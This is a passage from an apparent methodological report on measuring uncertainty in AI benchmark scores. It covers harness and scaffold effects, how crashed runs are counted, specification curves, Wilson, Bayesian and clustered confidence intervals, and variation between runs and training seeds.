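| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games with no instructions, so a model has to discover the rules by playing and remember them over many turns. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra selects what to save in visible notes. If it works out a rule but doesn't save it, it may have to discover the rule again.

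The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI built for its models. One preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. The other, called compaction, condenses a conversation that has grown too long. These seem to be the "two settings" in an OpenAI footnote, which says that they better match real-world use and do not specifically target this benchmark. The footnote does not give the 62.7% figure.

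The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, max for 62.7% and high for 99.9%. With both harnesses at max, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. The adapter also cost less at that setting, about $17,300 compared with $26,100.

The effect of effort also depends on the harness. The best and worst effort settings are 45.2 points apart in the standard harness, but only 3.2 points apart in the adapter. A general statement about how much Astra gains from extra reasoning would therefore be wrong for one of the two harnesses.

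ARC Prize considers both of Astra's results valid and plans to publish both on its leaderboard, clearly labelled. The standard harness is for comparing models under equal conditions, and the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed. OpenAI's table lists Astra's 99.9% with the adapter in the same row as Sol's 7.8%, which The Next Web points out came from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is about eight times Sol's score rather than almost thirteen times.

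### Scaffolds, infrastructure and scoring rules

The gap on ARC-AGI-3 is unusually large, but harnesses matter on more ordinary tests too. Epoch AI reports that switching only the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, changes scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch found that this choice had more influence than any other in setting up a benchmark. Simpler tests can be less sensitive. On GPQA Diamond, different prompts and sampling settings gave one open model average scores between 74% and 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant with 198 questions.

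A model's score can also depend on the interface the tester uses to connect to it. Epoch cites the developer MiniMax, which reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the generic one that many testers use on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks.

Anthropic's system card lists three scores for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The benchmark's maintainers measured 81% in the mini-SWE-agent harness. Anthropic ran the same configuration on its own computers and got 83%. The score in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, was 83.4%. Anthropic put the highest of the three in its summary table, where Fable 5 leads by 0.9 points. Anthropic also changed the harness for its own models because its previous one produced 2.7 times as many timeouts at the xhigh setting.

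A timeout can also interrupt a test, and testers often leave no record of such interruptions. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular software repositories for training and evaluating AI systems. None of them shows the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the headline score. One repository handles failures in two ways and is counted twice, which makes 51 entries. Of these, 31 drop such runs without a visible count, 11 include them in the score, and 9 log them elsewhere.

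How testers count crashed runs can change which model scores higher. If a model attempts 100 items, ten runs crash, and it solves 72 of the remaining 90, it would score 80% with the crashes excluded and 72% with them counted as failures. A rival that solved 76 of the 100 items without crashing would rank higher only if crashes counted as failures. According to Epoch, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. The missing 23 could shift the score on the full set by up to 4.6 points, depending on how many the model would have solved.

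Masters and colleagues also rescored saved outputs from earlier tests under different rules, without rerunning any models. The largest change was 20.9 percentage points, on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, where the pass rate fell from 34.2% to 13.3% under a different definition of success. On tau-bench, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The 20.9-point figure is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the error in a typical score. The audit also covered public repositories, and developers may handle failures better in the private software behind their launch tables. But readers can't assume this unless the announcement gives the counts. Masters and colleagues propose publishing the full record of every run together with the scoring rule, so that others can apply a different rule without paying for the runs again.

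### Why confidence intervals miss these differences

A confidence interval accounts only for chance error, but changing the harness or scoring rule changes the success rate itself. More runs of Astra in the Provider Adapter would only narrow the interval around a success rate near 99%.

In principle, an evaluator could treat the harness as another source of random variation and calculate a standard error across harnesses. That would require a random sample from a population of harnesses, but evaluators choose their harnesses deliberately, and nobody has defined the population.

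Social scientists face a similar problem when they analyse data, because they can often justify many combinations of variables, exclusions and statistical models. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, write that such choices involve "variability not reflected by standard errors". Their solution, now used in economics and other fields, is to run every reasonable combination. Researchers first list the specifications that are justified, statistically valid and not redundant, then plot all the results together, usually from smallest to largest, with the choices behind each one. Finally, they test whether the results as a whole are compatible with no effect.

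The team applied the method to three published findings, including one on whether hurricanes with female names are deadlier. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

### A specification curve for model scores

The published figures are enough for a small version that tests whether Fable 5 beats GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It combines three ways of handling Fable 5's safeguards with the three scores for GPT-5.5. The entries are Fable 5's lead in points:

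| Handling of safeguards | GPT-5.5 at 81% | GPT-5.5 at 83% | GPT-5.5 at 83.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards (88.0%) | +7.0 | +5.0 | +4.6 |
| Opus 4.8 takes over (84.3%) | +3.3 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Takeover counts as failure (79.1% at most) | −1.9 or worse | −3.9 or worse | −4.3 or worse |

Fable 5 leads in six of the nine combinations and trails in the three that count takeovers as failures, whichever GPT-5.5 score is used. A reader comparing the models therefore needs to decide how to treat refusals before considering who ran GPT-5.5. A proper curve would also give each combination a confidence interval.

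Astra's twelve ARC-AGI-3 results range from 17.5% to 62.7% for the six runs with the standard harness, and from 96.7% to 99.9% for the six with the adapter. Their average, about 71.5%, is not the score of any system tested. All twelve results exceed Sol's 7.8%, so the claim that Astra improves on Sol holds at every tested setting, but the size of the improvement depends on the setting.

Two studies from 2026 come close to full specification curves for language models. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 open-weight models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups, all of kinds that evaluators already use. The setups varied the order of the options, the prompt format and the method of reading the answer. Scores for gemma4-31b ranged from 31% to 89% across the setups, and four of the 12 models came first in at least one.

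That last result is less chaotic than it sounds, because two of the four models won 24 of the 26 setups, usually by about a hundred questions or more. The other two won one setup each, by one question and three questions, and those wins look like flukes. The study covers only multiple-choice tests, and the setting that mattered most was whether to read the model's written answer or compare the probabilities it assigned to the options, so the study is weak evidence about how much agent rankings would change between setups.

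In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) varied the instructions given to an AI judge. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, each answered 500 prompts, and GPT-4.1 compared the same answers under eight sets of instructions. On a scale where 50 is a tie, GPT-4.1 mini scored between 52.96 and 53.87 in the four setups where the judge reasoned before its verdict, and between 49.36 and 49.92 in the four where it gave only a verdict. The apparent winner therefore depended on whether the judge reasoned first, though the scores just below 50 are close to a tie.

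The final step is a joint test of two models, in which a tester could assume that the models are interchangeable. For each item, the tester would toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two models' results in all setups at once. The tester would then recalculate the whole curve, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the typical lead was at least as large as the real one. Each item's results are swapped in all setups together because the setups share items, so 26 setups are far from 26 independent tests.

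The value of a specification curve depends on which setups it includes. A developer could skew it by adding many near-copies of a favourable harness, or a critic could add absurd ones. Yorke recommends choosing a small set of plausible alternatives in advance and running each twice to show how much results change when the setup stays the same. A small set also limits the cost, since each of the twelve Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000.

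### When a model deserves its best harness

Developers can reply that a shared harness is not neutral. If a company trains its model to use certain memory features, a test without them measures a product that no customer has to use. On this view, every model should run in the harness that suits it best.

The argument works for claims about what a system can do. OpenAI's adapter relies on documented features that any customer can use, so 99.9% is a fair measure of how well Astra can play these games. The argument also works for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a capable attacker would build the best harness available. Epoch similarly considers a standard scaffold usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring the limits of what AI can do.

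A claim that one model beats another requires testing both under equal conditions, and the ARC-AGI-3 row in OpenAI's table does not meet that requirement. The table lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, and the official leaderboard gives 30.16%, but Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports 99.95%. Outside developers normally have access only to the public games, so the Strands and leaderboard figures probably cover different games. Even so, Opus 5 appears able to match Astra when it too has a rich harness. In the safety comparison with Claude models, by contrast, OpenAI used a generic harness for every model "for a fair comparison".

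Customising the harness for each model also risks optimising for the benchmark, as Epoch warns, and the Astra launch includes a borderline case. OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode, the test of code changes, with an added message that asked for "clean, mergeable code" and told the model not to create unnecessary test files. OpenAI says the message resembles one that Codex users already get and was not optimised for the benchmark. Customers who work in Codex can therefore accept Astra's 64.5% as reported. However, the footnote describing the message applies only to Astra, so the message may account for some of its 3.9-point lead over Sol. Running Sol with the same message would show how much.

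## Calculating the uncertainty of a single score

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with 198 questions. That is about 190 correct answers. Before calculating an error bar, an auditor has to decide whether the score describes Astra's accuracy on these 198 questions or on all the similar questions the test could have included.

### These items or all similar items

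*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, calls accuracy on a benchmark's fixed items "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on all similar items "generalized accuracy". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have very different error bars. Suppose Astra misses the same eight questions every time. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 190 out of 198, with no chance error. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because another set of 198 questions might have included five that Astra always misses, or twelve. If Astra instead has a 4% chance of missing each question, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points for both kinds of accuracy. It takes repeated runs to distinguish these cases.

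Announcements make claims of both kinds. OpenAI writes that Astra sets new records on a suite of math and science tests, which is a claim about those tests. It also calls Astra "a major advance for scientific discovery", and the 198 questions are relevant to that broader claim only as a sample of a larger set of problems.

It is less clear what population the questions are a sample of. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how the GPQA Diamond set was narrowed from 448 questions to the 198 that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. Generalized accuracy on GPQA Diamond therefore means accuracy on hypothetical questions that would pass the same filter. Error bars do not account for the difference between those questions and science as a whole.

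Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on GPQA Diamond and two other benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the findings, compares several ways to calculate an interval. The simplest uses a standard error, calculated by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. This works for generalized accuracy, but it gives intervals that are much too wide for benchmark accuracy because they include uncertainty from the selection of questions. Two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

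The narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy came from a generalized linear mixed model, a technique that is well established in other fields but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, every model has an ability, every question has a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the probability p of a correct answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution and estimates its spread from the results. Generalized accuracy is the model's average accuracy over that distribution. The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution. If they are badly wrong, the narrow interval is misleading. NIST notes that the method provides some ways to check the assumptions.

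Mixed-effects models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks in the BIG-Bench Hard collection, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are valid. They were more consistent on each table problem, but their performance varied more between table problems. Equal scores can therefore differ in how much of their error comes from each source. Readers can't do this analysis from the scores in a release announcement, because it requires the result for every question.

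### The standard error and the Wilson interval

If every item is simply right or wrong and the items are independent, the standard error for generalized accuracy needs only the score p and the number of items n:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For 190 correct answers out of 198, p is 0.9596 and the standard error is 0.0140, or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 93.2% to 98.7%.

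This interval is symmetrical, which is a poor fit for a score so close to 100%. If Astra's true accuracy were 92.2%, the standard error would be 1.9 points, but at 97.9% it would be only 1.0. The Wilson interval takes this into account. It consists of every true accuracy that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true accuracy instead of from the score. Solving for the two ends gives this formula, in which z is 1.96:

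[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For Astra the result is 92.2% to 97.9%. The interval extends 3.7 points below the score and 2.0 above it.

The calculation assumes one run per question. This may be wrong, because the other five scores in the row are probably averages over several runs. They are 94.6%, 93.7%, 92.6%, 93.7% and 95.3%, and none of them corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 198. Four runs per question is the smallest number that could produce all six scores.

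If Astra's score is also an average of four runs, the correct method is to average the runs for each question and calculate the standard error from the spread of those 198 averages. Counting 792 independent answers would halve the standard error to 0.7 points, but this would be wrong because four answers to the same question are not independent. The correct standard error would be between 0.7 and 1.4 points, so 1.4 is a cautious figure.

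Epoch AI measured 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 2.6 points, which matches the formula. For Qwen 3, which scored 70.7%, Epoch reports 2.7 points where the formula gives 3.2. Epoch may have averaged several runs, which would lower the standard error. Developers do not need to do the arithmetic themselves. The *GPQA* page in the documentation for Inspect, an open-source testing framework, lists a standard error beside each model's accuracy.

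### Perfect scores and small tests

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. In the standard error formula, 1 − p is then zero, so the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. That would mean that the model can never fail on a similar task, which no finite test can show. (A safety test with no observed failures has the same problem.)

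The Wilson interval still works. For a perfect score its lower end is n / (n + 3.84), so the number of items determines how much the score proves:

| Items, all correct | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 100 | 100% to 100% | 96.3% to 100% |
| 500 | 100% to 100% | 99.2% to 100% |

OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of items in ExploitBench, so readers of that page cannot tell which row is closest.

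*Not the Same Protector* (2026) reports several perfect scores, each from 30 trials, with Wilson intervals of 88.6% to 100%. All the trials used a single scenario, and the paper warns that the intervals do not support conclusions about other scenarios. A better formula would not change this, because the trials sample the model's behaviour only in that scenario.

The normal interval is also unreliable for scores just short of 100%. Astra's 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath probably means 40 problems out of 41. The normal interval for that score is 92.8% to 102.3%, which includes impossible accuracies above 100%. The Wilson interval is 87.4% to 99.6%.

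The normal interval relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent observations follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this works on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). Because they knew the true accuracy behind each of the 80,000 simulated benchmarks, they could count how often each type of interval contained it.

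With 100 items, 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals performed well even on the smallest tests. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. For Astra's GPQA Diamond score, it is 92.2% to 98.2%.

The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all true accuracies, and it can be larger near the top, where frontier models tend to score. Even with 198 items, the normal interval is unreliable when a model gets only about eight wrong. If a model's true accuracy on questions like those in GPQA Diamond were exactly 190 in 198, the normal interval would contain it in only about 90% of repetitions, compared with about 96% for the Wilson interval.

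Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution describing which accuracies are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the updated distribution after S correct answers out of n is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), a standard distribution in most statistical software. The interval is the middle 95% of this distribution. For Astra, the distribution is Beta(191, 9) and the interval is 92.2% to 97.9%, the same as Wilson's to one decimal place. Unlike a confidence interval, the Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy if the prior is reasonable.

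The main simulation favored the Bayesian method because it drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the method used as its prior. The team therefore repeated the simulation with true accuracies concentrated around 17%, 50% or 83%. The Bayesian intervals became too wide on very small tests, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of items grew. Their coverage generally did not fall below that of normal intervals.

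A later paper, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), supports the choice of Wilson for right-or-wrong items. It scored methods on coverage and width. Wilson and Jeffreys, a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior, did best on simulated data and also had good coverage on real test results. Normal intervals are still adequate for benchmarks with thousands of independent items, as Bowyer and colleagues accept, but the alternatives are about as easy to calculate and do no worse there.

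### Items that come in groups

All these formulas assume independent items, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones. A reading test may have several questions about the same passage, and ARC-AGI-3 has several levels in each game. Items in a group depend on the same passage or game, so a model that fails one is more likely to fail the others. Each extra item in a group therefore adds less information than an item from a new group.

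Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts the social scientists' solution, the clustered standard error. Its derivation starts with the residual of each item, which is the item's score minus the average score. To estimate the variance of the average, the analyst multiplies residuals in pairs, adds up the products and divides by n². If all items are independent, the products of different items cancel out on average, so only the squares of the residuals remain, and these lead to the ordinary standard error. If items in the same group (or cluster) are related, their products do not cancel and have to stay in the sum. The result is equivalent to adding up the residuals in each cluster and squaring the totals:

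clustered SE = √(sum over clusters of (total residual in the cluster)²) / n

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and the questions belong to 20 passages with five questions each. In the worst case, the model gets every question right on 16 passages and every question wrong on the other four. Each correct answer has a residual of 0.2 and each wrong one −0.8, so the residuals add up to 1 on each of the 16 passages and −4 on each of the other four. The squares of these 20 totals add up to 80, and the standard error is √80 / 100, or 8.9 points. The ordinary formula gives 4.0 points because it treats all 100 questions as independent, when here they provide no more information than 20 independent questions would.

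Real benchmarks fall between this case and full independence. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H test reading comprehension, and MGSM consists of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages. The last column follows from the ratio of the two standard errors:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
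|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

A developer who ignored the fact that DROP's questions are grouped by passage would publish an error bar a third as long as it should be. Miller concludes that the confidence intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report, one of the few to include them, are probably too narrow on reading tests for this reason.

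The error can be larger still when the same prompt appears many times. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), language models played games in which repeated trials shared a prompt and a history. Intervals calculated by resampling whole groups of trials were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals for individual models, and 7.6 times as wide for all models together. Wilson's formula corrects for scores near 0% or 100%, but it does not account for related items.

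### What economists learned about clusters

Economists encountered the problem in data on people who share a school, an employer or a state. Work by Kloek and Moulton in the 1980s showed how quickly the error grows. If every cluster has M items and any two items in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, the true variance is 1 + (M − 1)ρ times the ordinary estimate. With ten items per cluster, a correlation of 0.28 multiplies the variance by about 3.5 and the standard error by 1.88, the ratio Miller found for MGSM. In 1986 Liang and Zeger published a more general version that allows any pattern of correlation within clusters, and Miller's formula is a special case of it.

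The choice of clusters is not always obvious. In MGSM, they could be the maths problems or the ten languages. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the data alone cannot determine the choice. When researchers sample whole clusters, adjusting the standard errors is justified because the population contains clusters they did not sample. For MGSM, a claim about maths problems in general requires clustering by problem. Clustering by language as well makes sense only if the claim extends to languages outside the test.

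Abadie and colleagues simulated a study in which the clustered standard error was 25 times as large as the ordinary one. The ordinary one was correct because the sample was random and included all 100 clusters in the population. Choosing between the two standard errors is the same as choosing between benchmark and generalized accuracy, applied to groups of items.

Clustered standard errors are also unreliable when there are few clusters. The formula estimates the variance from one total per cluster, so for a benchmark with 500 tasks from five software projects, the estimate rests on only five numbers. Two standard corrections help. One multiplies the variance by G / (G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and the other replaces 1.96 with a larger value from the t distribution. With five clusters, together they make the interval almost 60% wider.

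MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) write in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that there is "no magic number" of clusters that makes clustered standard errors reliable. Twenty can be enough if the clusters are similar, while 200 can be too few if they are not. The worst cases include samples in which one cluster is much larger than the rest. In a simulation with half of the data in one of 201 clusters, a test that should have given a false positive 5% of the time gave one almost 50% of the time. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend routinely checking results with a wild cluster bootstrap, which recalculates the test many times, each time flipping the signs of all the residuals in randomly chosen clusters.

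Bowyer and colleagues offer a Bayesian alternative for small benchmarks. It assumes that each cluster has its own success rate, which varies around the language model's overall accuracy. The method draws 10,000 combinations of overall accuracy and spread between clusters, then weights each by how well it predicts the number of correct answers observed in each cluster. The interval is the middle 95% of the weighted accuracies. In their simulations of small clustered benchmarks, only this method had the right coverage at every size, while intervals from Miller's clustered standard error contained the true accuracy too rarely. The simulated data again came from the model that the Bayesian method assumes, but the method's coverage was still close to right when the team changed the distribution of true accuracies.

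### Choosing a method

The first row of this table applies to claims about the fixed items alone, and the others to claims about all similar items.

| Benchmark and data | Method |
|---|---|
| Fixed items only | Run each item several times and use the variation between runs of the same item |
| Independent right-or-wrong items, up to a few hundred | Wilson or Bayesian interval |
| Any number of such items, with a score near 0% or 100% | Wilson or Bayesian interval |
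| Thousands of independent items, with a score in the middle range | Normal interval |
| Several runs per item | Average the runs for each item, then use the spread of the averages |
| Many clusters of similar size | Clustered standard error, with the number of clusters stated |
| Few clusters, or one that dominates | Bayesian cluster model or wild cluster bootstrap |
| Item-level results for many models | Mixed model, after checking its assumptions |

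## Measuring variation between runs and between training seeds

A model's score changes from run to run, and it would change again if the developer retrained the model with the same recipe. A confidence interval from a single run covers only part of this variation.

### Four sources of variation

| Source | What can differ | Effect of repeating the test |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Random choices while writing | Averages out |
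| The grader | An AI judge's verdicts, wrong answer keys | Random verdicts average out, wrong keys do not |
| Machines and time limits | Memory, speed, network traffic | Averages out only across different machines and days |
| The training run | Random starting point, order of the data | None |

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each at random from the likely candidates. Testers can set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, but tiny rounding differences between calculations still change some choices. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues. The study tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures, with ten runs of each combination, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of a combination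 differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a run from the average, had a median of 1.5 points and was no lower at temperature zero.

In two runs at temperature zero, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next step slightly differently. In one run, it then searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

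Detecting a true gap δ between two models on the same items with 80% power takes about 15.7 × (σ/δ)² runs of each model, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 1.5 points, each model needs 9 runs for a 2-point gap and 36 for a 1-point gap. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark in OpenAI's table, Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.3 points. If runs vary as much on that benchmark, detecting a true gap of that size would take nearly 400 runs of each model.

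Grading also introduces errors. A tester can measure an AI judge's inconsistency by having it score the same saved answers again, but a wrong answer key produces the same wrong verdict every time. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, a problem that more runs would not correct.

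### Machines and time limits

For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line coding tasks, under six resource limits. When the system stopped any task that exceeded its recommended resources, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Without limits, 0.5% did, and the model's score was 6 points higher (p < 0.01).

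Fewer crashes explain only part of the increase. At three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1% but the score hardly changed (p = 0.40), because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while the error rate fell by only 1.6 points. The extra memory made new approaches possible. On one task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, which works only with generous resource limits, while others write the mathematics from scratch.

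The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and match.

Testers choose the memory limit, as they do the harness, so repeating the test under the same limit doesn't average out its effect. Server traffic is closer to random variation. Anthropic noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day, though it has not measured this formally. Twenty runs on one afternoon when servers are slow could all be affected, so testers should spread them over several days.

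### Splitting the error between items and runs

The law of total variance divides the chance error in a score into two parts:

total variance = variance between items + variance between runs

Suppose a model has probability pᵢ of solving item i. The variance between items is the average squared distance of these probabilities from their mean. The variance between runs is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero for an item the model always solves or always fails and largest for one it solves half the time. With N items and K runs of each, the standard error for all similar items is:

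SE = √[(variance between items + variance between runs / K) / N]

More runs reduce only one of the two terms, the variance between runs. In Bjarnason and colleagues' results, for example, Devstral-2, a model from the French company Mistral, solved 34.9% of the 500 issues in one harness, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The total variance is 0.349 × 0.651, or 0.227. The variance between runs is 500 × 0.015², or about 0.113, so each term accounts for about half of the total.

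| Runs per item | Standard error, these 500 items | Standard error, all similar items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 |

The last column stops falling at 1.5 points because extra runs add no new issues. Doubling the number of issues, with one run each, would reduce the error as much as unlimited runs on the existing issues.

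The share of the total variance that comes from differences between runs depends on the system and the test. It was only about a quarter for Devstral-2 in the other harness, where the model scored 63.5%. It is two thirds in an example by Miller in which item difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. In that example, averaging five runs cuts the total variance to 47% of its single-run value and averaging twenty cuts it to 37%, but it can never fall below 33%.

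Lowering the temperature is no substitute for more runs. It can make a model always solve an item that it would otherwise solve 60% of the time, and always fail one that it would otherwise solve 40% of the time. In Miller's true-or-false example, this removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between items, which more runs cannot reduce.

### Wang's measurements

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) contains the largest set of measurements. Wang calls variation between items data noise and variation between runs prediction noise. He compared more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of results for individual questions. The data include about 1,000 answers per model to every question in MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. For SWE-bench Verified, Wang had only one result per issue from the public leaderboard.

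In comparisons between models, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half as large as the standard error from prediction noise. On SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth as large when the two models were versions of the same model that differed only in later training.

These ratios apply to the gap between two models on the same items, while the even split for Devstral-2 applies to a single score. Items that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other, so much of the data noise cancels in the gap. Extra runs therefore help more in a comparison than with a single score. If data noise is half of prediction noise, five runs reduce the standard error of the gap by 40% and twenty reduce it by about half.

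Wang also found that total noise is predictable. With one run per model, the standard error of the gap between two models' scores is roughly √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is their approximate score and N is the number of tasks. This is the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models scoring about 84% on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, it is 3.9 points, so a 3-point lead could easily be chance even on identical machines.

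A common mistake is to run a benchmark several times and publish the spread of the overall scores as the error bar. This omits data noise, the variation that comes from which questions were sampled. Wang calls the confidence intervals in the original Terminal-Bench paper incorrect for this reason, though they would be right for a claim about only those tasks. The spread of a few overall scores is also an imprecise estimate of prediction noise, the variation between runs on the same questions. In Wang's simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate of prediction noise based on the individual questions had about one five-hundredth of the variance of one based on the overall scores.

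All of Wang's data come from tests that score whether answers are correct, so the ratios may not hold for safety tests. The analysis also does not account for questions that come in groups.

### How often agents repeat their successes

Variation between runs matters in itself to someone using an agent, because an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks is easier to work with than one that fails a different 30% each time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models for this variation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). An earlier version of the study, which the team described in Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs.

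Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from tau-bench, a customer-service test. The team had dropped the other 24 because earlier research had found errors in them.

The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful attempts. A model that succeeds on all five attempts, or fails on all five, scores 1. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Average consistency was low for all models. Overall reliability, which also includes robustness to changes and the accuracy of a model's stated confidence, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases.

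Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The way consistency is calculated may also contribute, because a model that fails every task gets a perfect consistency score, while a model with 50% accuracy can score anywhere from 0 to 1. Consistency is therefore hard to interpret without accuracy.

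The consistency score can also be used to calculate an error bar. An average consistency of 0.7 on GAIA, for example, would imply a standard deviation between runs of about 2.4 points. The study used only one harness per benchmark, so other harnesses could give different results.

### Claimed gains that shrank

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested whether published improvements in mathematical reasoning would hold up over repeated runs. They first ran nine small models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24, a competition with 30 problems. The paper calls this figure a standard deviation, but if answers to the 30 problems are independent, the standard deviation of the scores cannot exceed 9.1 points, so the figure is probably the difference between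 the best and worst runs.

The team then retested published models in a single setup, with ten runs on the smallest benchmarks. Several models came from applying reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to the same base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The table gives four of the results, with the standard deviation of a single run:

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
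| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks. Of the models trained from this base model, only DeepScaleR had robust gains across benchmarks. Reinforcement learning did better on other base models, so the results do not show that it fails in general.

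The paper reports no significant improvement for STILL-3, but the case is closer than that suggests. Each score is an average of ten runs, so its standard error is about a third of the standard deviation in the table. STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME'24 is therefore about 2.6 standard errors, which is significant for those 30 problems. The gain on AIME'25 is only 1.7 points, which could easily be due to chance, so there is little evidence that STILL-3 is better at such problems generally.

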